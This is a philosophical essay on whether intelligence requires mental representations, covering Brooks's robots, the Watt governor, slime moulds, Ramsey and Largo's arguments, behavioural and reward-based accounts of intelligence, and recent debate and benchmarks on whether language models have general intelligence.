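In the 1980s, robots typically took in sensor readings, built an internal model of their surroundings, used the model to plan, and only then moved. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, thought robots could do without the model. His paper *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991) described robots made of many parts that worked in parallel, each doing its own sensing and acting. These robots ran without supervision in ordinary offices.

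Müller (2007) explains in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?* that the basic unit of Brooks's design is a reflex, in which a sensor feeds a small logic circuit and the circuit drives a response. Units with timers can pass signals to each other along wires, but they don't share a memory. Once one layer of units works, an engineer can add another that suppresses the inputs of existing units or blocks their outputs. A robot called Allen had three layers. The lowest kept it from hitting things, the next made it wander around, and the third sent it to explore distant places. Allen had no model of the room, in keeping with Brooks's slogan that "the world is its own best model". If someone moved a chair, Allen's sonar returned a different echo, and there was no map to correct.

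If Allen is intelligent and has no representations, then even the weakest version of the necessity claim, which covers only the intelligent things we know of, is false. The easiest reply is that Allen isn't intelligent, since it only wanders around without bumping into furniture. Brooks hoped that higher intelligence would emerge as engineers added layers, but Allen doesn't show that it would. However, anyone who gives this reply must also say that any animal that turns out to work like Allen isn't intelligent, and that might include some insects.

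The other reply is that Allen does have representations. Müller points out that the states of its circuits depend on the states of its sensors, and that Brooks wrote that each sonar return represents a repulsive force. Elsewhere Brooks described such states as mere numbers that one process passes to another. A historical article with almost the same title as Brooks's paper *Intelligence without Representation* quotes him complaining that critics had misread him. He had rejected explicit representations of goals and traditional AI's ways of representing the world, but he allowed "partial models of the world".

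Another of his robots, Toto, built a network of connected points as it wandered and used the network as a map to track its location. The connections between the points presumably matched the connections between places, so Toto comes close to having a representation even by a demanding structural standard like Gładziejewski's.

Müller concludes that Brooks's machines contain about as much representation as traditional AI systems, and that Brooks abandoned central control rather than representation. Müller thinks people believe intelligence needs representations because they picture an agent inside the machine working on them. Once that picture is dropped, Müller considers intelligent agents without representations a promising prospect, though not conscious ones. But the representational view doesn't require a central controller. A state could control a single reflex because of what it means,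 as in Grzankowski's fruit-picking animal. Brooks's robots are therefore better evidence against central planning than against the first condition.

### The Watt governor

In 1995, the philosopher Tim van Gelder argued against representations using the example of James Watt's governor, a device that keeps a steam engine's flywheel turning at a steady speed while the load and steam pressure change. The flywheel turns a vertical spindle, and two hinged arms with metal balls on their ends hang from the spindle. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens.

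Bechtel, in *Dynamics and Decomposition*, describes how van Gelder contrasted this device with an imaginary computational governor. The imaginary one would measure the engine's speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate how far to move the valve, move it, and start again. It would need something inside it to stand for the speed. Watt's governor has no such sequence of steps, and van Gelder described the movement of its arms with an equation:

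d²*θ*/d*t*² = (*nω*)² cos *θ* sin *θ* − (*g*/*l*) sin *θ* − *r* d*θ*/d*t*.

Here *θ* is the angle between the arms and the spindle, *ω* is the engine's speed, and *n* is a gearing constant, so *nω* is the speed of the spindle. The length of the arms is *l*, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, and *r* measures friction at the hinges. The first term on the right describes the outward swing from the spinning, the second the pull of gravity and the third the friction. Once the arms have settled at a steady angle, the equation reduces to

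cos *θ* = *g* / (*l*(*nω*)²).

For example, half-metre arms that turn once a second settle at about 60 degrees. If the spindle slows by a fifth, they drop to about 39 degrees. Another equation describes how the engine's speed depends on the valve, and therefore on the arms.

Van Gelder thought it was a mistake to say that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed, although the angle clearly varies with the speed. We can explain how the governor works without mentioning representation, and many things correlate without representing each other. The correlation is also imperfect. The equation gives the arms' acceleration, not their position, so the angle lags behind the speed after a sudden change of load. The arms also change the engine's speed while the engine is moving them. Van Gelder thought this continuous two-way influence was too subtle to describe as one thing representing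 another.

Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, replies that the angle of the arms does represent the flywheel's speed. It doesn't matter whether engineers use the word "represent", as long as their explanation relies on one state standing in for another. The flywheel's speed depends on steam pressure and load, the arms respond to the spinning of the spindle, and the valve responds to a mechanical linkage. The speed doesn't act on the valve directly, so to understand why the device works, we have to see that the angle stands in for the speed and that the valve uses it.

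The lag doesn't help van Gelder much, because a slow thermometer still indicates the temperature, even if it is wrong for a while. His point about explanation would also imply that people have no representations. As Tonneau observes in discussing Ramsey, brains are physical systems too, so we never strictly need representations to explain how they function.

A defender of the representational view can safely reply that the governor isn't intelligent, since van Gelder never said it was. He offered it as a model of how minds might work. The governor might make it easier to imagine an intelligent creature without representations, which would count somewhat against the claim that representation is part of the concept of intelligence. But a device that only regulates speed gives little reason to think such a creature is possible. A defender who requires original meaning can even accept Bechtel's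 interpretation, because Watt designed the arms to control the valve, so any meaning the arms have is derived.

### Slime moulds and plants

Living things avoid this complication because nobody designed them. The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single enormous cell that spreads in a network of tubes and has no nerves. *What comparative biology reveals about the explanatory role of representations* (2026) discusses experiments by Audrey Dussutour and colleagues in which slime moulds had access to several foods with different mixtures of nutrients. The moulds adjusted how much they took from each food according to their nutritional state. Researchers often describe this behaviour with words like "decision-making" and "preferences".

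The 2026 abstract explains the feeding without representations. Parts of the network grow and absorb nutrients at different rates, with constant feedback between the organism and the food around it. On this account, a shortage of protein might make the network grow more where it touches protein-rich food, and the growth would slow as the shortage disappeared, without any part of the cell having to represent protein or an ideal diet.

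Plants solve a similar problem underground. When a root reaches soil rich in nitrate, a source of nitrogen, the plant tends to grow more side roots there, especially if its other roots are short of nitrate. Chemical signals travel between the roots and the shoots, so the growth of one root can depend on how much nitrate is available to another. Again, we can describe the whole process as chemistry and growth.

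A defender may deny that these organisms are intelligent, and many people would agree. Coelho Mollo treats whether plants, fungi and bacteria are intelligent as an open empirical question, because the answer depends on how general and flexible their behaviour turns out to be. But if a slime mould did well on every reasonable test, a defender who still called it unintelligent purely because it had no representations would be assuming the claim in dispute.

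The defender may instead say that these organisms do have representations. A chemical signal in a plant varies with the nitrate supply and affects root growth, and evolution presumably favoured it for doing so. By Millikan's standard, a flow of adrenaline has content, so the signal probably does too.

The 2026 abstract places the boundary between slime moulds and the box jellyfish *Tripedalia cystophora*. In experiments published in 2023, these jellyfish learned to associate visual patterns with collisions and then avoided obstacles. The learning took place in small sensory structures that contain nerve cells. It was specific to particular patterns, depended on timing and lasted when conditions changed. The abstract concludes that the jellyfish must have internal states that preserve a relation between sight and collision, and that representations become necessary for explanation once neurons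 appear.

This is a reasonable case for an internal memory, but a memory might be just a stronger connection between a detector and a muscle, and Ramsey would ask why anyone should call that a representation. The jellyfish also sees the obstacle as it turns, so the state guiding it at that moment responds to something present. The abstract describes the learned states as guiding behaviour in contexts that aren't currently present. That is true of the past collisions, but less clearly true of the obstacle the animal avoids.

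### What the replies cost

Müller repeats an Australian joke about a "Weather Rock" that hangs from a tree outside a club. According to a sign, a wet rock means rain and a swinging rock means wind. The rock does carry information about the weather, but if carrying information were enough for representation, the first condition would exclude nothing.

If the state must also control behaviour, the rock no longer counts as having a representation, but Allen, the governor, the slime mould and the plant still do. Representation in this sense may well be necessary for intelligence, but only in the way that having parts is necessary for being a clock. The condition is so easy to meet that it would be strange to worry about whether a language model meets it.

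A stricter notion might require Gładziejewski's decoupling and error detection, so that a system must be able to use a state while its target is absent and discover that the state is wrong. Toto may qualify, but Allen, the governor and the slime mould probably don't, and the jellyfish is a doubtful case. Every organism or machine that behaves well without such states then becomes a possible counterexample. The defender can always deny that it is intelligent, which is easy for slime moulds but would be much harder for bees or spiders, if biologists found that they managed without representations of the strict kind.

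An intermediate position treats representation as a matter of degree. Sims argues that intentionality, the property of being about something, lies on a continuum and need not involve conceptual content. A slime mould might then have some intentionality, though much less than a person. This fits the view that intelligence also comes in degrees, but it makes the first condition less useful, because a defender would have to say how much representation is enough.

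Rowlands (2017), in *Arguing about representation*, suspects that whether cognition requires representations is a spurious question. Even if there is a fact about which things are representations, Rowlands sees no practical or theoretical use in trying to settle whether cognition needs them. That seems right about the governor, since van Gelder and Bechtel agree about how every part of it moves. The question is more useful when the answer affects what we expect a system to be able to do, such as deal with things it can't currently sense.

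### Tasks about absent and abstract things

In 1994 the philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio argued that examples like Brooks's robots and the governor left out the hard cases. Allen always has echoes to respond to, and the governor is connected to the engine. Clark and Toribio called a problem "representation-hungry" if it concerned something absent or something abstract, meaning that the relevant things share no physical signal. Facchin's *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge* gives the example of the pope's belongings. His ring, robes and hat look nothing alike, so nobody can pick them out by responding to one visual feature.

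Clark and Toribio's own example was about macaques. A high-ranking female often decides a fight by supporting one side, and she tends to support monkeys who groom her. Other macaques avoid fighting those monkeys long after seeing the grooming. They can't tell whom to avoid from what they see now, so it seems they must have stored what they saw, along with something about the group's hierarchy.

This gives the defender a principled reason not to count Allen as intelligent, if intelligence includes being able to deal with what isn't there. But as Facchin emphasises, Clark and Toribio allowed that an unexpected explanation without representations might work even for these tasks, and said only that nobody had produced one. Their argument therefore supports the claim about the intelligent animals we know much more strongly than the claim about every possible intelligent thing.

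Facchin tries to dissolve the challenge rather than answer it. In Facchin's view, it presupposes that the environment generally doesn't supply the information needed to deal with absent or abstract things, but often it does. For example, a woman called Benedetta lands at Malpensa Airport, about 60 kilometres from the centre of Milan, and wants to see the cathedral. She has never been to the city, so she can't have a mental map of it. She takes a train to the central station, follows the signs to the yellow metro line, counts three stops and walks up the stairs to the cathedral. Her phone, the signs and passers-by can supply the information she needs along the way.

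Facchin gives many other examples. Expert bartenders line up different glasses in the order of the drinks so that they don't have to remember it. Some wasps use a chemical to mark places they have already visited. Robots with no memory storage have learned to get through mazes by keeping the information they need in their position relative to the walls. Some bacteria and yeasts, which have no neurons, prepare for a stress when they meet a cue that usually precedes it.

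Benedetta's journey shows that the world can replace a map in the head, but not that it can replace everything in the head. Airports also have signs to the toilets and the taxis, so we need to explain why she follows the ones to the train. The obvious explanation is that she wants to see the cathedral, which is still 60 kilometres away. Facchin considers a version of this objection and replies that the aim was only to show that her surroundings contain the information, not to prove that she has no representations. That is a fair answer, but it doesn't refute the first condition, since her goal may be the kind of meaningful state that the condition requires.

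For one of his examples, Facchin does argue that the system has no representations. In 1988 Paul Gorman and Terrence Sejnowski trained neural networks to tell underwater mines from rocks by their sonar echoes. No single feature of the echo distinguishes the two, so the task is abstract. Yet a network with its inputs connected directly to its outputs did it fairly accurately. It had no hidden layer, which is where researchers usually look for a network's representations. Facchin argues that its connections don't count as representations either, because they stay fixed while the network works and each one contributes to many different answers. But networks with a hidden layer did better. Few people would call a mine detector intelligent, and the example shows only that a system can handle some abstract distinctions without representations, not that a system could handle all of them that way.

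Facchin also argues that critics of representations have already met the challenge by their opponents' own standards. Theorists who explain vision through representations say that a circular image on the retina could come from a ball, or from a ball twice as big and twice as far away. So no visible object has a signal of its own, and everything we see counts as abstract. They also say that signals from our moving limbs reach the brain too late to guide fast movements, so our own bodies count as absent. Then any creature that sees and moves is doing something representation-hungry, and Clark and Toribio had already granted that simple robots see and move without representations. But a defender of representations needn't accept that all seeing and moving is equally difficult. The robot Allen only has to turn away from a strong echo, whereas a person catching a ball has to judge its size, distance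 and speed.

Degenaar and Myin (2014), in *Representation-hunger reconsidered*, doubt that appealing to thought about absent and abstract things can advance the debate. They think that whether we need representations to explain such thought depends on whether we need them to explain more basic forms of cognition. This may underestimate how much the two differ. In a dark, quiet room, someone can plan a journey or solve *x*² = 9 with nothing around her that supplies the answer. Facchin sets aside cases like dreaming as exceptional, which is reasonable for a claim about how we usually think. But even a few such cases are good evidence that human beings have representations, though they leave open whether a creature that always relied on its surroundings could be intelligent.

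### Ramsey's case against a definition

Ramsey, who had earlier challenged philosophers to explain what job a representation does, made a different kind of argument in 2017, against defining cognition as the processing of representations. Under that definition, a theory without representations isn't a theory of cognition at all. His argument doesn't need a counterexample, and someone who thinks the brain is full of representations can accept it.

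Ramsey thinks this definition restricts research for no good reason. Scientists often find that the truth is stranger than anyone expected. The link between thinking and representation comes largely from philosophical tradition and from common sense, which explains what people do by what they believe, remember and imagine. Ramsey compares it with the old assumption that everything mental is conscious. Descartes thought the idea of unconscious thought made no sense, but psychologists now study unconscious memory and perception. Ramsey also mentions Esther Thelen and Linda Smith, whose explanation of how infants learn to walk doesn't use representations and so wouldn't count as cognitive science under this definition.

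The definition also prevents evidence from refuting the theory it is supposed to support. Most philosophers regard the representational theory of mind as an empirical explanation, but if a process without representations doesn't count as cognitive, nobody could find a cognitive process without them. Ramsey says a representational theory of an ability should have to compete with other theories of that ability rather than win by default.

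Finally, the definition encourages empty uses of the word "representation". Researchers want others to take their models seriously as models of cognition, so they have a motive to call something in those models a representation. Ramsey quotes Murat Aydede, who found it hard to see how neural networks could be models of cognition unless their units represented something. Ramsey thinks this pressure is one reason so many scientists apply the word to any inner state with effects. Supporters of representations should object to this loose usage as much as anyone, because it leaves their theory with very little content.

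Ramsey would rather define cognitive science by its subject matter, as we define geology as the study of rocks and mountains. Memory, perception, reasoning and language belong to it, whatever turns out to explain them, but the regulation of the heartbeat doesn't unless scientists find a good reason to include it. He accepts that, on this definition, behaviourists were also doing cognitive science, even though they refused to discuss inner representations.

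Much of this applies to intelligence too. If having representations were part of what "intelligent" means, nobody could discover that intelligent animals have them, just as nobody could discover that bachelors are unmarried. Yet scientists who find map-like activity in a rat's brain seem to learn something about how the rat solves problems. The temptation to stretch the word "representation" is also at least as strong here, since anyone who wanted to call a machine intelligent would have a reason to find representations in it.

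Ramsey's alternative is harder to apply to intelligence. He says that little depends on where the borders of cognitive science lie, but calling something intelligent credits it with an ability. People who agree that Block's lookup machine produces sensible conversation can still disagree about whether there is any intelligence to explain. Pointing to the subject matter doesn't resolve that disagreement, which is about the subject matter itself.

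His argument also has little bearing on the other versions of the necessity claim. A defender could present the first condition as the result of an investigation, as chemists can when they say that all water is H₂O. Grzankowski calls it a hypothesis, which is how Ramsey thinks such claims should be treated, but a hypothesis needs evidence. Ramsey knows of good scientific reasons to think that some areas of cognition involve representations, but of none to think that they all must.

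### Largo's first argument

Largo applies Ramsey's idea to intelligence directly. *Rethinking intelligence* argues as follows:

1. Intelligence requires mental representations.
2. Mental representation is a scientifically problematic concept.
3. Therefore intelligence is a scientifically problematic concept.

Largo would rather give up the first premise than accept the conclusion, and adds that scientific accounts of intelligence don't seem to need representations. The second premise draws on doubts about whether mental representations form a scientific or natural kind, a class whose members have enough in common for scientists to generalise about them. The long dispute over what a toad's brain cells represent gives this premise some support.

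The conclusion doesn't follow from every version of the first premise. Every known living thing depends on genes, and biologists disagree about exactly what counts as a gene. But we can recognise a living thing without first deciding what a gene is, so the disagreement doesn't make "living thing" a problematic concept. Similarly, intelligence could depend on representations even if philosophers have trouble defining them. That trouble would make the concept of intelligence problematic only if we needed the concept of representation to say what intelligence is. So Largo's argument, like Ramsey's, works best against the claim about the concept.

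The argument is also provisional. Largo recommends dropping the requirement "at least until we have a more robust account of mental representation". A concept can be poorly developed because research is unfinished, and a better theory of content would remove the reason for avoiding it. Intelligence would also remain a problematic concept without representations. Coelho Mollo remarks that after about a century, intelligence researchers still struggle to say what they are studying, and admits feeling the appeal of abandoning the notion of intelligence altogether.

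Largo also complains that such requirements are anthropocentric, meaning that they take human beings as the standard without justification. Coelho Mollo warns that a notion of intelligence that favours one species, or living things over machines, may stop researchers from recognising forms of intelligence unlike ours. For the same reason, he thinks we shouldn't assume at the outset that only one kind of mechanism can produce intelligence.

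Whether the charge is fair depends on what the defender means by a representation. If intelligence required beliefs that could be put into sentences, the requirement would plainly favour humans. But toads, rats and Othello networks can meet weaker versions, and Grzankowski explicitly allows for alien minds. We came to think of representations partly by reflecting on our own beliefs and memories, which is a reason to look for evidence from other species. Still, a requirement first identified in humans can turn out to be general. People first learned about oxygen partly by studying candles and human breathing, for example, but fish need it too. Coelho Mollo similarly allows that future research could show that intelligence requires a particular kind of organisation.

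### Only some forms of intelligence

Coelho Mollo also asks what representations would explain if we stopped treating them as a requirement for intelligence. He observes that representations don't set intelligence apart, because cognitive scientists also use them to explain rigid behaviour, such as perceptual biases and fixed routines. An explanation of intelligence would have to include what is special about the representations involved.

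He suggests that representations can help a system behave in very general and flexible ways if it can store them, reuse them in different circumstances, revise them with experience and combine them in new ways. Language does this very well. Someone who understands "the dog chased the cat" can also understand "the cat chased the dog" by rearranging the parts. Such representations would help explain why people can cope with so many unfamiliar situations.

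Coelho Mollo thinks rich representations explain only some forms of intelligence. An animal that finds its way around flexibly, or keeps track of relationships in its group, may need only something like a map or a family tree. Even simpler structures may be enough for less general behaviour. Where rich representations are present, they are still only part of the explanation. A person with a notebook can solve problems that she couldn't solve in her head, and what counts as flexible behaviour depends on an animal's body and needs.

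This counts against the view that all intelligence depends on language-like thought. It is a weaker objection to the first condition, which requires only internal states with some meaning, because a map is a representation too. Coelho Mollo leaves open what the "simpler structures" are and whether they represent anything. He also says that general, flexible, goal-directed and adaptive behaviour arguably requires computing over representations of some kind. A defender of the first condition could accept everything he says about the limits of language-like representations and still hold that every intelligent thing we know of meets that condition.

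## Accounts of intelligence that leave representations out

Anyone who drops the representational view's two conditions still has to say what separates intelligent systems from other systems. The main alternatives are based on behaviour, reward, learning or predictability. They differ widely on which of Block's lookup-table machine, a thermostat, a plant and a current language model count as intelligent.

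### Behaviour

Coelho Mollo calls a system intelligent if its behaviour is often enough general, flexible, goal-directed and adaptive. A fox that lives on a city's rubbish shows all four features. Its behaviour is general, meaning appropriate in many different circumstances, because the fox finds food in parks, gardens and car parks. It is flexible because the fox goes round by the fence when someone shuts the gate. It is goal-directed because the fox's movements suit a goal that a fox plausibly has. It is adaptive because the fox now avoids a garden where a dog once chased it.

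Coelho Mollo drew these features from definitions that scientists had already proposed, and chose them to meet five requirements:

- **Species-neutrality.** The notion mustn't favour one species in advance, for example by making chess or logic the standard.
- **Origin-neutrality.** It mustn't favour evolved systems over designed ones, or the reverse.
- **Multiple realisability.** It must leave open which mechanisms can produce intelligence.
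- **Epistemic distinctiveness.** It must do some explanatory work that "cognition" and "rationality" don't already do.
- **Responsiveness to scientific practice.** It should refine the way researchers use the word without overturning it.

A purely behavioural account of intelligence can easily stay neutral about mechanisms, but the representational view is not neutral, at least if it requires representations before anyone has investigated the mechanisms.

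Coelho Mollo treats the four features as evidence of intelligence rather than a definition of it, much as a doctor uses symptoms to diagnose measles. A patient can have measles without a visible rash, and a person with locked-in syndrome can be intelligent without showing any of the four features. In that case, he would rely on other evidence, such as whether the person belongs to a kind that typically behaves intelligently.

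The features also come in degrees, and "often enough" has no exact value. Coelho Mollo prefers a vague threshold to saying that nearly everything has a little intelligence, because "intelligence" would then mean little more than "cognition". The chess computer Deep Blue falls below his threshold. It chose winning moves, which he is willing to call rational, but it could do so only in chess.

### Reward in every possible environment

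In *Universal Intelligence*, the computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted a single scale for people, dogs, flies and machines. IQ wouldn't work, because it ranks a person against other people. They couldn't assume that every subject would understand instructions, so they used rewards, as researchers do with animals.

In their framework, an agent *π* acts on an environment *μ*, which sends back observations and rewards. The agent's universal intelligence is

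Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*),

where the sum covers every environment in *E*, the set of environments that a computer program could generate. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect in *μ*, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it.

Simple environments therefore count for more. An environment with a 5-bit program has a weight of 1/32, so an agent whose expected reward there is 0.8 adds 0.025 to its score. An environment with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They point out that ordinary intelligence tests reward the same preference, for example when someone has to continue a series of shapes.

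*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The weights given to environments also depend on which computer runs the programs. If switching computers makes one environment's program ten bits longer, that environment counts for about a thousandth as much.

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, explain that a computation can only approach the exact score in the limit, which makes a practical test hard to build. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, uses related mathematics for a practical test. One problem is to continue the list "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro", where the rule is to go clockwise round the Mediterranean. A problem's difficulty depends on how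 much information it takes to specify the rule and how many steps it takes to apply it. Twelve language models did worse as this difficulty rose, with a correlation of −0.79. The measure therefore predicts which problems are hard without testing people on them first.

### Efficiency of learning

François Chollet, the AI researcher behind the ARC series of abstract puzzles, thinks that high scores can be misleading. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that developers can "buy" skill at a known task by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data. He regards skill as a product of intelligence, and measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In outline:

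intelligence ≈ skill at unfamiliar tasks ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience).

If two people reach the same standard at a new game, one after 50 rounds and the other after 50,000, the faster learner has shown more intelligence. The full measure also depends on how much each task differs from what the system has met before, and on the range of tasks considered.

Chollet disagrees with Legg and Hutter about that range. He thinks humans are specialists whose abilities happen to apply to many tasks. For instance, people are good at finding short routes between points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb at finding the longest route. He therefore recommends measuring machines on tasks that matter to people. For a fair comparison, he thinks the tasks should assume only knowledge that humans seem to be born with, about objects, agents, small numbers and basic geometry.

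Such a test is hard to keep useful. Hernández-Orallo reports that several versions of Chollet's ARC have saturated, meaning that models now score too well to be told apart, and that its designers have had to rebuild it.

### Prediction

Dennett's intentional stance is a way of predicting what something will do. Someone playing against a chess computer can predict its next move by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules, and then asking what it ought to do. This is much easier than working out the move from the computer's circuits. For Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if this strategy predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail.

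Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, apply this idea to chatbots. They argue that we attribute understanding to other people because it lets us predict what they will do while ignoring very complicated processes in their bodies. They would ask when it is reasonable to treat a language model as though it understands, instead of whether it "really" does.

Dennett's account leaves out less than the others. It keeps meaning, since beliefs have content, but it doesn't require each belief to correspond to a separate internal state that carries its meaning. It is also an account of belief, and a foolish person can have as many beliefs as a clever one. To turn it into an account of intelligence, we would have to add a standard for judging how good the system's choices are.

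### Largo's three criteria

In *Rethinking intelligence*, Largo suggests judging intelligence by behavioural success, mechanistic complexity and learning conditions. He says that language models' success deserves to be taken seriously, but that their mechanisms are more limited and less efficient than the human brain. He adds that they need far more examples than a child does and learn less flexibly. He concludes that they are less intelligent than humans in very relevant respects.

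Largo offers these criteria as examples and doesn't say how to weigh them against one another. "Complexity" also needs explaining. Block's machine follows a trivial search procedure, but its table would be larger than any brain. If the size of the table counts toward complexity, the machine is extremely complex, which is presumably not what Largo intends.

### Four cases

The table shows what each account implies about each case. Most of these verdicts are inferences from the accounts, since their authors discuss only some of the cases.

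| Account | Block's machine | Thermostat | Plant | Current language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coelho Mollo | Passes, as an accepted exception | Not intelligent | Depends on its behaviour | Probably intelligent |
| Legg and Hutter | Could score very highly | Tiny score | Low score, hard to measure | Much higher than a thermostat |
| Chollet | None | None | Little or none, unless it learns new skills | Some, after an enormous amount of experience |
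| Intentional stance | Treating it as a believer works until the table runs out | Adds almost nothing | Helps a little | Works well for many purposes |
| Largo | Succeeds, but learns nothing | Narrow success, simple, learns nothing | Complex, with limited success | Intelligent in some respects, less so than humans |
| Representational view | Fails both conditions | Fails, if meaning must be original | Depends on the theory of content | Depends on what is inside |

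Block's machine causes the most disagreement. Its table covers only conversation, so it would do badly in most of Legg and Hutter's environments. But a larger table could store an action for every possible history of observations and rewards up to some length. Because the total reward in each environment is limited, a long enough table could come as close as we like to the score of any agent. Legg and Hutter's formula places no restriction on how an agent chooses its actions, so the table would count as about as intelligent as the agent it copies.

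Chollet's measure assigns the same machine no intelligence, because the programmers supplied all its skill in advance and it never acquires any more. This agrees with the representational view, but for a reason that doesn't involve meaning. It also shows that an account can leave out representations without being purely about present behaviour, since we can't apply Chollet's measure without knowing what a system started with and how it learned.

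The representational view can count plants as intelligent more readily than Coelho Mollo's account does. By Millikan's standard, a plant probably meets the first condition, and it may meet the second if evolution can give content a causal role. Coelho Mollo waits for evidence about the plant's behaviour.

For language models, the two accounts differ mainly in the evidence they need. Coelho Mollo can look at what the models do, while a defender of the representational view has to wait for researchers to establish what the models' internal states mean and whether that meaning matters. Of Coelho Mollo's features, adaptivity is the hardest for language models to show, because a model adjusts to what a user tells it during a conversation but its underlying network usually doesn't change afterwards.

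### The claim that human-level intelligence has arrived

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in a *Nature* comment in early 2026 that language models already have general intelligence. Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes their standard as breadth and depth, meaning ability in many areas, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and strong performance within them. They don't require perfection or mastery of every subject, because no human would qualify. They also don't require a humanlike mechanism.

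Their evidence comes in three levels, from lowest to highest: adequate conversation, expert performance such as solving doctoral-level problems, and revolutionary scientific discoveries. They credited models with the first two and pointed out that few people reach the third. Research has since advanced, and *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions AI-assisted, computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the flow of fluids.

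Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes the group as saying that we don't look inside other people's heads to check that they understand. We infer it from what they say and do, and the group's argument depends on the claim that we should judge machines the same way.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin replied on the same site that the comparison is unfair because, when a person speaks well, we also know that a human brain produced the speech, which is relevant evidence. He gives the example of an apple in a shop. A quick look is normally enough to tell that it grew on a tree, but not if you know that many people have been working hard to make convincing imitations. This is a good reason to ask for more evidence from a machine than from a person, but it doesn't show that the machine is unintelligent. Maudlin therefore assumes what is in dispute when he says that language models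 prove that an unintelligent system can give good answers without being larger than the universe.

Maudlin's argument also gives only partial support to the representational view. He says that intelligent systems must produce their answers in ways "appropriately similar" to ours. Meaning might be the important similarity, but so might learning or some other feature of the process.

Chen and colleagues do discuss representations when they consider the objection that language models have no model of the world. A commenter on Daily Nous quotes their answer that a system has a world model if it can work out what would happen under different conditions. This makes representation a matter of behaviour. The test is also too easy, because Block's machine would pass it if his programmers had stored a sensible answer to every "what if" question.

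Other replies concern the word "general". Daniel Story noticed that Chen and colleagues begin with a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, but later say that requiring tasks that involve a body is anthropocentric. Will Conner argued that general intelligence plausibly requires forming new goals in new situations. The group answers that an oracle that spoke only when asked a question could still be intelligent. That seems right about intelligence in some sense, but Conner's argument was about general intelligence.

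People also disagree about whether a measure of intelligence should account for the resources used. A commenter in Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* proposed comparing machines with humans who use the same amount of energy and space. Otherwise, he said, we might fire a projectile from a huge cannon, compare its path with a bird's and announce that we had achieved flight. In reply to a similar complaint about training data, Chen and colleagues say that a chess master who needed ten years to reach a certain level plays as well as one who needed a single year. Chollet could agree that they play equally well and still say that the faster learner is more intelligent. One side measures performance and the other measures performance relative to the resources used, and the ordinary word "intelligence" covers both.

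The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities. It similarly concludes that the answer to the whole question may therefore be yes in one sense and no in another.

### Easy questions, asked many times

*Humanity's First Exam* shows how uneven these abilities are. Kelly and colleagues at Google wrote questions that are easy to explain and most people can answer, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept only questions that at least one of several models got wrong and at least three out of four people got right. Each question has three close variants. The researchers put all 544 questions to 18 models, six times each, and estimated how often a model would answer all four versions correctly four times in a row, which takes sixteen correct answers.

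The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8 percent of the time on a single try and met the sixteen-answer standard for 92.4 percent of the question groups. Claude Opus 5.5 was right 91.2 percent of the time on a single try but met the stricter standard for only 63 percent of the groups, because small error rates add up over sixteen answers. For most models, failing one version of a question was only a weak sign that they would fail the others, which suggests that they often had the ability but didn't use it consistently.

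The study doesn't show that people are more reliable. Individual people answered 90.8 percent of the original questions in the final set correctly, below the best models' single-try scores. Each person answered a question only once, so the study doesn't measure how often someone would get sixteen right in a row. If each answer had an independent 90.8 percent chance of being right, that would happen about 21 percent of the time, but human mistakes are probably not independent. The questions are also a biased sample, since Kelly and colleagues chose ones that were hard for models and easy for people.

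On the larger set of candidate questions, people did best on images and worst on mathematical and step-by-step tasks, while the models did best on the mathematical tasks and worst on images, which accounted for about three-quarters of their wrong answers. Some of the models' mistakes look like a lack of flexibility. In about 8 percent of wrong answers, the model solved a well-known version of a puzzle and missed the detail that the researchers had changed, or accepted a false assumption in the question. But people made this kind of mistake too. When asked about an event that never happened, three out of four named a real treaty.

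These results fit Coelho Mollo's account reasonably well. The models' behaviour is general, and how reliable it must be to count as "often enough" depends on why we are asking. An engineer who wants to automate a hospital's prescriptions needs much higher reliability than a scientist who wants to know whether a system is intelligent at all. The results provide little evidence about whether the models meet the representational view's conditions, because Kelly and colleagues examined the models' answers and not their activations. A model that miscounts mugs might represent the wrong number, or it might have no state that represents their number.

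### Detecting intelligence and saying what it is

A defender of the representational view can accept all these scores and object that a test for something doesn't tell us what it is. People used litmus paper to identify acids long before chemists explained acidity in terms of hydrogen ions. Similarly, flexible behaviour and fast learning might be signs of intelligence, while intelligence itself consists in having meaningful states that guide behaviour.

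Some of the alternatives allow for this. Coelho Mollo says he isn't looking for the essence of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that intelligence is only that. Millière and Buckner similarly distinguish performance from competence, since a system can do well on a test for the wrong reasons or do badly despite having the ability.

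Legg and Hutter are less accommodating, since they present their formula as a definition of machine intelligence in the broadest reasonable sense. The defender can answer them with the enlarged lookup table, which could match a brilliant agent's score by a trivial method. Dennett would reject the distinction itself, because he thinks that once we know how well the intentional stance predicts a system, there is no deeper fact about whether it really has beliefs.

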